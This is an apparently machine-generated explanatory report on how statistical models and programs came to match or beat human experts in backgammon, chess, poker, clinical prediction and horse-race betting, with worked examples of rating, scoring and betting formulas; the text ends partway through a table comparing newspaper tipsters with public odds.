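# How quickly algorithms overtook human experts in betting, chess, finance, poker and forecasting

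## What it means for a program to overtake an expert

Between the 1980s and 2026, computer programs caught up with or passed the best human experts in several contests that people had long regarded as tests of judgment, including horse-race betting, chess, poker, some of the work of investing, and estimating the probability of world events. All of these contests left dated records, which help show how long each change took, what drove it and what became of the experts. This history matters outside the contests because many jobs consist largely of judgment.

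This report calls each of these contests an arena, meaning that people and programs make the same kind of prediction or decision and are both scored on the results. Professional judgment is rarely scored this way, since an employer who turns down an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done. After a horse race, everyone can see which horse won and who backed it. The human competitors in arenas are strong, since a poker professional who plays badly goes broke, and the records go back decades. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, gave organised competition most of the credit for the rise of chess programs in the 1970s, because it forced programmers to face how good their programs were. Without such tests, he wrote, "the world must rely on expert testimony to evaluate AI systems."

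A bettor or an event forecaster predicts something in the outside world, and the forecast does not affect the outcome. A chess or poker player chooses moves against an opponent who responds to them, but choosing a move also involves predicting how the game will end if it is played. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that does this explicitly. A neural network estimates the expected result of the game for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. Poker adds hidden cards. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right decision depends on what the opponent probably holds. The player must infer this from the opponent's bets, which depend in turn on what the opponent infers about the player's cards. Finance has elements of both, since a fund predicts prices, but its own trades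 and its rivals' trades move them.

### Four milestones

"Overtaking" can mean at least four things, which can happen many years apart. The *first win* is the first time a program beats a top human in a fair, public test. A *routine lead* begins when the best program reliably beats the best human. The *end of useful human help* comes when a person working with the program does no better than the program alone. *Displacement* occurs when human experts lose money, work or standing to programs, which may happen long after a routine lead or never.

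Backgammon shows why it is misleading to name a single year in which machines overtook experts. On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the newly crowned world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 in a match for $5,000. But after going through the five games, Berliner concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". He also had the program choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa had had a real choice. It picked Villa's move 51 times. Of its other 29 choices, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse; Berliner did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the rest. The program had also had somewhat better dice rolls, and Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a match that short against a world-class opponent about one time in three. The fairness of the test is also debatable, because the organisers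 had put the program inside a remote-controlled robot that rolled about and bumped into things, and Villa may not have taken it seriously at first.

Later results support Berliner's view. Tesauro reports an estimate by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. Tesauro's own program, TD-Gammon, lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in late 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. A second version lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A third lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games, a result that Tesauro published in 1995. These are small samples in a game with dice, but they all suggest that programs neared parity with the best players more than a decade after BKG's famous win, and still had no routine lead. Chess had a similar gap. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts,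 2020) counts nine years between the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the first machine rating above the best human one.

Human help can still be useful after a program starts to beat experts routinely. Robertie thought the third version of TD-Gammon would be the favourite against anyone in a long session, because it never got tired or careless. He also saw small errors in its endgame and in its handling of the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. A human partner who corrected only those errors would have improved the program's play, even if the partner was the weaker player.

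Displacement is an even looser measure of overtaking. Chess programs have been far stronger than any person for years, but *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, suggests that AI has arguably improved human performance instead of supplanting it. *Superhuman intelligence already exists* (Stafford) points out that more people play chess than ever and that the world championship between humans draws larger audiences than before. Spectators pay to watch people compete, which is not true of most work. Stafford also allows that programs may replace people "in a mediocre way that is good enough", in which case displacement could come before programs routinely outperform experts.

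### Measuring the gap between two players

Chess has the best yardstick of any arena, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 rating points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That is about 91 points over a hundred games, some of them from draws. With a gap of 200 rating points, the expected score is 0.76.

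Favourites in real games have scored a little less than the formula predicts. For a gap of about 400 points, the official table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 92%, close to the formula's value. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million rated games from 2007 to 2010. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%. Across the whole pool the curve had the right shape, but ratings had spread too far apart, so that a gap of 60 points reflected a true difference of about 50. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (FIDE, 2025), FIDE compressed the whole scale in March 2024, partly on a proposal from Sonas, to bring results back into line with the table.

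A harder problem in comparing people with machines is that an Elo rating only has meaning within the group of players who produced it. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006 by comparing a program's rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers with Kasparov's 2851 on the human list. Taken at face value, that 51-point lead gives the program an expected score of 0.57. But the programs on the Swedish list had earned their ratings by playing one another, a weakness Sonas had pointed out in 2003. The 2006 date is therefore perhaps accurate to within a few years at best.

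Poker players and bettors measure their *edge*, the average gain per hand or per bet. Poker researchers express it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g for milli-big-blinds per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Players usually speak of big blinds per hundred hands, and one of those equals 10 mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues report that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin, and that a player who folds every hand in the two-player game loses 750 mbb/g, giving up a full big blind on one hand and half of one on the next. If the big blind is $2, an edge of 50 mbb/g comes to ten cents a hand, or $100 over a thousand hands. With that edge, the better player can still easily lose a short match because of the cards alone.

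### Measuring a forecast

Event forecasters state probabilities, and a 70% forecast can't be marked right or wrong when the event happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.81. The 90% forecast is therefore better by 0.08 if the event happens but worse by 0.32 if it doesn't, so it scores better on average only if events of this kind happen more than 80% of the time.

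Because the errors are squared, a forecaster does best by stating an honest estimate. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects the luck in the event itself, which no forecaster can change. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau to encourage honest forecasts, having seen forecasters hedge to suit whatever scoring system was in use. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he warned that announcing only certainties would not beat the system.

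Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which makes every score twice the modern one, and a published score may be on either scale. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. A forecaster who knew only how often it rained, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. In a drier place with rain one time in ten, a forecaster who said 10% every time would be no more skilled but would score 0.09, which is better than Brier's forecaster. Brier scores therefore allow a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

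In finance the raw score is money, which is a poor guide to skill because a fund can earn more simply by taking more risk. Suppose that in one year cash earns 2%, the stock market returns 8% and a fund returns 12%, four points more than the market. If the fund's holdings rise and fall one and a half times as much as the market does, anyone could have had the same exposure by borrowing at the cash rate to buy more of the market, and would have earned 2 + 1.5 × (8 − 2), or 11%. That leaves one point that might be skill, before fees. Another measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides the return above cash by the volatility, the typical size of the swings in returns. If the fund's volatility was 20% and the market's 12%, both have a ratio of 0.5, and by this measure the fund did no better than the market. Claims that a program "beat the market" therefore depend a good deal on which adjustment its owners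 made.

### The price as an opponent

In betting and finance, a program usually competes against a price. Prediction markets show most plainly how a price works as a forecast. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay 100 cents if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a price of 62 cents implies a probability of 62%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% expects to gain 8 cents a share by buying, and the buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 50% bets against the event. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so it combines what all the traders know.

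Market prices are imperfect forecasts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts and found that the same price can correspond to different probabilities, depending on the subject, the time left before the event and the amount traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared exchanges with statistical models built on opinion polls. Every market-based forecast of the US presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based one, and Kalshi was also more accurate in the state and Senate races. The national result is weaker evidence than the state and Senate results because one election settled every day's forecast at once. Markets are particularly weak when trading is thin, and accuracy suffered in contests for single House districts, where Kalshi's markets ran for only six days and few people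 traded.

A program can forecast much better than a human expert and still lose money betting at the market price. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, the expert estimates 50%, the program estimates 65% and the market price is 68 cents. Measured against the true chance, the program's squared error is 0.0025, about 94% lower than the expert's 0.04. But because its estimate is below the market price, the program bets against the event, paying 32 cents for a share worth 30 cents on average, and loses an average of 2 cents per share. To profit, a forecaster has to be right where it disagrees with the price, and the price already reflects much of what the experts know. A tipster's published pick may contain real information and still earn its readers nothing, because other bettors have read it too.

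A poll-based model can also beat market prices. The same comparison of exchanges and polls tested how an imaginary trader would do by believing one forecaster and betting accordingly. On control of the House, a trader who believed the poll-based model FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's, though poll-based models had lost to the markets on the presidency. House control is again a single outcome, so this is little evidence of how often models beat prices.

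The standard is higher at the racetrack than in chess, where a program has only one opponent to beat. A betting program must beat the combined opinion of everyone else betting, including other programs, by more than the track's cut. Bets go into a parimutuel pool, which the winners share after the track takes its cut, so the odds depend on how the bettors divide their money. If a fifth of the money is on one horse, the crowd's implied forecast is that it has a 20% chance of winning. With no cut, a winning $1 bet would return $5. If the track keeps 20% of the pool, the bet returns $4, and the horse must win more than 25% of the time for bets on it to make money. A large bet also shortens the odds, which reduces the bettor's profit.

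## Simple formulas beat clinicians but do not replace them, 1954 to 2000

Decades before programs beat the best people at chess or poker, simple formulas matched or beat psychologists, psychiatrists and admissions officers at predicting how people would turn out. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two methods. In the clinical method, a professional reads a person's file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, a clerk puts some of the same facts into a formula or table, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

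One of the studies in the book, by the psychologist Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the university in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades from their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test, using weights from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of whom had doctorates, made their own predictions from the same two numbers, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Such studies usually measure accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The extra information did not make the counsellors more accurate than the clerk. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the counsellors' correlations were 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's were 0.45 and 0.70.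 Meehl called this a tie in 1954, though he later counted the men's result as a win for the formula.

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of parole from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. The tally's predictions of success on parole were right 76% of the time, slightly less often than those of two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also declined to judge an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the tally covered every prisoner.

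Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie because the study contained a statistical error. Meehl's conclusion in 1954 was cautious. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and researchers had tested some of the formulas on the same cases they had used to set the weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

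In another study in the book, by Melton, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable formula, and the other three beat it by margins that could have been luck. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula alone. That last result was only borderline significant, but it suggests that by 1954 people could no longer improve on the formula in this narrow task.

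### How a formula beats the expert who chose its inputs

Experts lost to these formulas even though people usually chose the inputs, which often included an expert's own ratings. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors rated particular features of each biopsy, then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

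Dawes's example of two applicants to a graduate programme shows how a formula combines test scores and grades. One applicant has 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Test points and grade points are not comparable, so the formula converts each number to its distance from the applicants' average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and then adds the two distances. If test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the first applicant is 1.33 above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.4 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.2, and ranks higher.

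Now suppose a committee member's mood leads them to count test scores double. The totals become 1.87 and 1.6, and the first applicant ranks first. If the same person later weighs the two numbers equally, the order reverses again, although nothing about the applicants has changed. A formula with either set of weights would at least treat every applicant the same way.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. These "models of the judge" used no information about the true diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the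 psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The imitation wins because it leaves out the judge's departures from his or her own policy. Goldberg's algebra separates the effects:

judge's accuracy = (model's accuracy × how closely the judge follows the model) + valid insight that the model misses.

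For the typical psychologist, the model's accuracy was 0.31 and the ratings correlated 0.77 with the model. Multiplying these gives 0.24, the part of the psychologist's accuracy that came from the model's policy. Insight beyond the model added about 0.05, bringing the total close to the psychologists' actual average of 0.28. Departing from the policy therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.07, and the real insight in those departures made up for most of that loss. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised accuracy to 0.35, since many of their individual lapses cancelled out, but a clinic would need 29 people to read every file.

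A formula's other advantage is that its weights can come from outcomes instead of an expert's beliefs. Weights fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses reached 0.46, against 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. But Dawes showed that good weights matter less than one might expect. He and a colleague, Corrigan, gave random weights to the inputs from several earlier studies, making sure only that each input counted in the right direction. They made ten thousand such formulas for each study, and also tried weighting every input equally. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome that Dawes reported for three of the tasks.

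| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. This is evidence against reading Goldberg's result as a model distilling the expert's wisdom. The useful knowledge was which inputs to include and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same inputs tend to rank people similarly. Even if one formula gives double weight to the first of two unrelated inputs and another gives double weight to the second, their results correlate 0.80.

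Fitting weights helps only when there is enough data. Dawes said it takes 15 or 20 past cases per input. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per input, and fitting helped a good deal. The Illinois study had 90 students for 10 inputs, or 9 per input, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones.

The Oregon row reflects worst on admissions committees, but it is also the weakest evidence. Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings on a comparable scale. The committee had also admitted all of them, so its ratings probably varied less among them than among all applicants, and less variation lowers a correlation.

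### How large the lead was

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies comparing human judgment with a formula or other fixed procedure, on subjects including medical diagnosis, violence, job success and company bankruptcy. On average the fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 showed the two to be roughly equal. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct.

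That is a solid lead, though the formula clearly won fewer than half the studies. Its record is more impressive than the tally alone because the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less. A tie is also a practical win for the formula if it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. More training and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common.

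It is less clear whether the formulas routinely beat the best clinicians, because most of the evidence concerns typical clinicians and few of the early studies scored them individually. In the studies that did score individuals, the best people usually came close to the formula or fell a little short. In one study that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of the firms, and nine of the officers did better than that.

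### When an expert should overrule the formula

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for the expert. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible who learned this would ignore the formula. No formula can include every such fact, and although each is rare, together they may affect many people.

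Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that it helps clinicians much. If a clinician agrees with the formula on 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, the two are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. A clinician with good reasons for most of the disagreements would therefore be more accurate overall. The studies show that clinicians rarely are, so their departures from the formula are usually wrong at least as often as right. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to depart from the formula, because anyone can verify it and it will almost certainly keep a person from going out. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed is harder to verify and predicts behavior less reliably.

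Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this argument. Many disagreements with the formula come from the clinician's inconsistency rather than from special facts, so deliberate overrides could be right more often than not without this showing in the overall results. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and recommended that clinicians override a formula only when the case for it is very clear.

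Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's finding applies when there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases. Much of a clinician's work, such as deciding what might be wrong, does not meet these conditions.

Intuition can be trustworthy under other conditions. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that trustworthy intuition requires regular cues to what will happen next and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can have both, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally can't, however confident they feel. Parole boards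 get poor feedback because they wait years for results and never learn how the prisoners they refused would have behaved. This may help explain why a tally of 21 facts could compete with psychiatrists in 1928, when no machine could challenge a chess master.

### Why practice barely changed

In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to choose graduate students, all of them only for a first cut before people made the final choice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, but dropped it because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. Dawes also quotes a dean who noted that a formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2, and dismissed the difference by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." According to Grove and Meehl, most professionals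 were still making such predictions by judgment in 1996.

Experiments have since reproduced something like the Ann Arbor episode. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting from application data how well business students had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

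Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. These participants had not watched the algorithm fail, which probably explains much of the difference between the two findings. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. A clinician deciding whether to adopt a formula is in much the same position as those professionals.

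Psychology is probably only part of the explanation. Meehl's 1986 list of reasons for resistance included professional pride and the fear of losing work, and the people with those motives often decided whether to use the formula. Refusing also did them little harm. A bettor with poor forecasts loses money to people with better ones, but a clinic that predicts badly may never find out, and its patients can't easily compare it with another. Formulas did spread in consumer credit, where lenders lost money on their own bad predictions.

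Formulas did occasionally replace people in clinics. *Predictions based on the actuarial method*, a page from an online psychology textbook, retells a story that Cohen and Hannigan published in 1978. Cohen found a way to predict very accurately which of a clinic's clients would stay with its programme. Once the clinic could make the predictions without her, it fired her.

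## Statistical models beat the racetrack, 1980 to 2001

Gamblers could use a formula without asking an employer or a committee, and they soon found out whether it made money. In the 1980s a few of them built computer models to beat the bookmakers on American college sports and then the crowd at the Hong Kong racetracks, and they succeeded at both. Many of the figures for their winnings come from their own recollections. Their methods are better documented because the most successful of them, Bill Benter, published his.

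### The Computer Group bets on college sports

Mike Kent was probably the first person to bet on sports using a computer, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Sports Betting Revolution Started With a Nuclear Engineer* (2026). In the early 1970s he tested reactor designs for Westinghouse. He wrote a program to rate the company softball team, then turned to college football. By 1979 his program drew on seven years of data, according to The Daily Beast's *The Godfathers of Sports Betting*. That year he quit his job and moved to Las Vegas.

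Kent had to beat the point spread, which is roughly the betting market's forecast of the winning margin. A bet on a nine-point underdog pays off if the team wins or loses by fewer than nine. Sports Illustrated's *Using Your Computer For Fun And Profit* (1986) drew on FBI affidavits to explain how the program's output reached the people placing the bets. A number from zero to nine showed how heavily to back each team at a given spread. In 1985, West Texas State rated a seven as a nine-point underdog, a six at eight and a half points, and a four at eight.

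Kent disliked carrying bags of cash, so he partnered with Ivan Mindlin, a surgeon and heavy gambler who took over the betting. Their operation became known as the Computer Group. Its bets were large enough to move the spread, and it learned to exploit this. If it wanted to bet on Texas A&M, it might first back Southern Methodist early in the week until the spread moved from six points to eight, then put twice as much on Texas A&M at the better spread.

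Sports Illustrated gave the group's reputed success rate as 60% to 65%. American bookmakers usually ask bettors to risk $11 to win $10, so a bettor must win 52.4% of bets to break even. *The Computer Group*, in the newsletter mustbemoose, cites ledgers showing $14 million won on $135 million of bets between 1980 and 1985, a return of about 10%. Kent claimed to have won $3 million on $23 million of bets in the 1983 college football season, a return of 13%. At the usual odds, those returns correspond to winning about 58% and 59% of bets. The reputed rate was therefore probably a little inflated, though 58% would still be a large edge. An FBI informant's figure of $25 million in a single year is hard to reconcile with the ledgers, unless it includes winnings by the many associates who bet on Kent's numbers without his knowledge.

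Accounts differ even on who wrote the program. Sports Illustrated credited Mindlin and never mentioned Kent. Billy Walters, a member of the group, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Kent had written it and done all the original handicapping (*Billy Walters tells tales about new Sports Gambling Hall of Famers*). FBI agents, who suspected illegal bookmaking, raided more than 40 sites in January 1985, and the group folded in 1987. Walters and others were later tried in federal court and acquitted, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Walters arraignment postponed after debate*.

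### From a horse's record to a probability

Horse racing was harder to beat. A bookmaker who takes $11 bets to win $10 keeps about 4.5% of the money if the bets on the two sides balance, while a racetrack commonly keeps 17% or more of the pool. A bettor also has to estimate the chances of perhaps a dozen runners at once. One earlier system profited from inconsistencies between the betting pools, without estimating which horse was best. It used the crowd's own odds to find good bets in the place and show pools, which pay out on horses that finish near the front. Hausch and Ziemba (1985) extended this method in *Transactions Costs, Extent of Inefficiencies, Entries and Multiple Wagers*.

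Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, tried to improve on the crowd's opinion itself. They used a multinomial logit, a formula that economists had developed to predict which of several options people choose. It starts, like the formulas that beat the clinicians, with a weighted sum of facts:

score = *b*₁ × average speed rating + *b*₂ × prize money per race + …

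It then turns the scores of all the horses in a race into probabilities that add up to 1:

chance of winning = e^score / (sum of e^score over every horse in the race).

Suppose three horses have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Raising e (about 2.718) to those powers gives 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each result by their total, 5.37, gives the horses' chances of winning, about 51%, 31% and 19%. If a fourth horse with a score of 1 joins the race, the first horse's chance falls to 34% although nothing about that horse has changed, a drop that a formula grading each horse separately would not reflect.

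A computer sets the weights by searching for the values that would have given the actual winners the highest probabilities. Bolton and Chapman had only 200 races, a small sample for estimating about ten weights. They got more data from each race by treating the runner-up as the winner of a race without the first horse, and the third horse as the winner of a race without the first two. They stopped at third place because jockeys with no chance of prize money may stop trying.

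*Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* used factors including recent speed, career winning percentage, the weight carried, the starting position and the jockey's record. Another factor marked horses that had been running over much shorter distances. According to cyda's 2020 summary of the paper, average speed over recent races explained the most about race results, and the weight carried explained little once the formula included the other factors.

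It was hard to make money from the formula's probabilities. Cyda gives the average returns from several ways of betting on them. One method aimed to maximise expected profit regardless of risk and lost 39.5%, because small errors in the probabilities led to large, bad bets. Another aimed for the fastest long-run growth of the bankroll and lost 14.1%, partly because its bets became big enough to shorten the odds. Treating the bankroll as $1,000 before every race reduced the loss to 6.4%.

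Returns turned positive only when Bolton and Chapman also excluded long shots and bets with a thin expected profit. They tested nine cut-offs for the expected return and 26 for the chance of winning on just 50 races, so luck could easily have produced the profit. Chapman later had ten times as much data. In *Still Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (Chapman, 2008), which first appeared in 1994, a 20-factor model made a profit on 2,000 Hong Kong races with one-unit bets, but by then two gamblers had been winning there for years.

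### Benter and Woods in Hong Kong

Bill Benter had left college to count cards at blackjack in Las Vegas, where he joined a team led by Alan Woods, an Australian former actuary. By about 1984 both were on a blacklist that a detective agency supplied to casinos, and Woods suggested betting on horses in Hong Kong. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018), Hong Kong residents were betting about $10 billion a year on horses by the 1990s, more than people in the United States. The betting pools were so large that a big bet didn't drastically lower the odds. The Hong Kong Jockey Club kept about 17% of the money bet.

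Benter found Bolton and Chapman's paper in a university library in Las Vegas and taught himself statistics and programming. Woods sent back yearbooks with the results of thousands of races, and two typists spent nine months entering them into a database. In September 1985 Benter flew to Hong Kong with three computers. By the following summer he and Woods had lost $120,000 of their $150,000 stake.

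They then fell out because Woods offered new money only in return for 90% of the partnership. Bloomberg Businessweek places the break in 1986, while Aitken's obituary of Woods, *Super-punter lived life others only dream about*, puts it in the early 1990s. Woods hired programmers to improve Benter's code and was making money by the time Benter returned with fresh capital in September 1988. Benter recalls winning $600,000 in the 1988–89 season, losing a little in the next and winning about $3 million in 1990–91. Woods made $10 million in 1994–95. Two years later, Benter's team made more than $50 million in a single season.

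Bloomberg Businessweek checked what it could against court records, other documents and dozens of interviews, but the early season totals come from Benter himself. There is better evidence for the scale of the winnings. Aitken put Woods's fortune at more than US$600 million when Woods died in 2008, and Bloomberg Businessweek's sources put it at about US$800 million. The Jockey Club also acted as though the winnings were real when it suspended both men's telephone accounts in 1997, saying it had to protect the general betting public.

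Much of the work between 1986 and 1991 was finding better factors. Benter's model had about 20 in 1988 and more than 120 by around 2000. He would think of something that might affect a horse, collect the data and test whether it improved the predictions. He was convinced that temperature mattered, so he travelled to an archive in south-west England and copied out years of Hong Kong weather records by hand, but they made no difference. Adding the number of days since a horse's last race did improve the predictions.

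### Adding the crowd's odds to the model

Around 1990, Benter began combining his model's estimate of each horse's chances with the probability implied by the public odds, which the model had not used before. His profits rose sharply, and he considered the change his most important innovation.

Sung and Johnson (2007), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models*, set out the method. The first stage is a logit like Bolton and Chapman's, using only facts about the horses, jockeys and conditions. The second stage is another logit with just two inputs, the logarithm of the crowd's probability and the logarithm of the model's. This is the same as multiplying powers of the two probabilities:

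combined chance = (crowd's chance)^α × (model's chance)^γ, divided by the sum of the same product over all the horses in the race.

Past races determine α and γ, the weights given to the forecasts. These races must be different from the ones used to fit the model, or the model would get too much weight.

In a three-horse race, the crowd's probabilities might be 50%, 30% and 20% and the model's 40%, 27% and 33%. If α and γ are both one half, the combined chances are 45%, 29% and 26%. With a 17% cut, a winning $1 bet on the third horse returns $4.15. Going by the model alone, a bettor would expect to get back $1.37 for each dollar staked on that horse. The combined estimate reduces that to $1.08, so the bet is still worth making, but with a much smaller stake.

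The larger figure is usually wrong because a model's biggest disagreements with the crowd include its biggest mistakes. Some bettors have seen the horse limping or heard something from the stable, and their money moves the odds. Such facts are the racetrack's equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. Because Benter's formula included the odds, it took account of these facts without anyone having to list them or overrule the program. The method was also practical, since a computer could run the first stage hours before a race and the second in the last minute or two of betting, when the odds were nearly final.

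Sung and Johnson, who describe Benter's success as anecdotal evidence for his method, ran an independent test on 1,675 races at Wolverhampton in England from 1995 to 2000. They deliberately used factors like Bolton and Chapman's, which had been public for years, so the odds should already have reflected them. On the 565 races held back for testing, simulated bets made money with both the two-stage method and a single formula that combined the odds with the other factors, but the two-stage method earned substantially more. The test covered only one track and relied on final odds, which a real bettor would have had to estimate.

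Benter's own figures appear in his 1994 paper, *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, which reported five years of profitable betting. He measured how well each set of probabilities fitted the results. For every race, take the logarithm of the probability given to the horse that won, and add these up over all the races. Then do the same for a forecaster who gives every horse in a race an equal chance. The fit is

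1 − (forecast's total / equal-chance total).

The measure of fit is 0 for a forecast no better than giving every horse an equal chance, and 1 for a forecast that gave every winner a 100% chance. The public odds had a fit of 0.1218, Benter's model 0.1245 and the two combined 0.1396.

If every race had ten runners, equal chances would give each a 10% probability of winning. The crowd would typically have given the winner 13.2%, the model 13.3% and the combination 13.8%. (These are geometric averages, because probabilities multiply from race to race.) The model alone was barely better than the crowd. Combining them helped much more because each made mistakes that the other did not.

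### What the newspaper tipsters added

In the same paper, Benter turned the picks of about 48 newspaper tipsters into a set of probabilities and compared them with a simple model that had only nine factors. He then combined each with the public odds.

| Forecast | Fit alone | Fit combined with the public odds |
|---|---|---|
| Public odds | 0.1237 | – |
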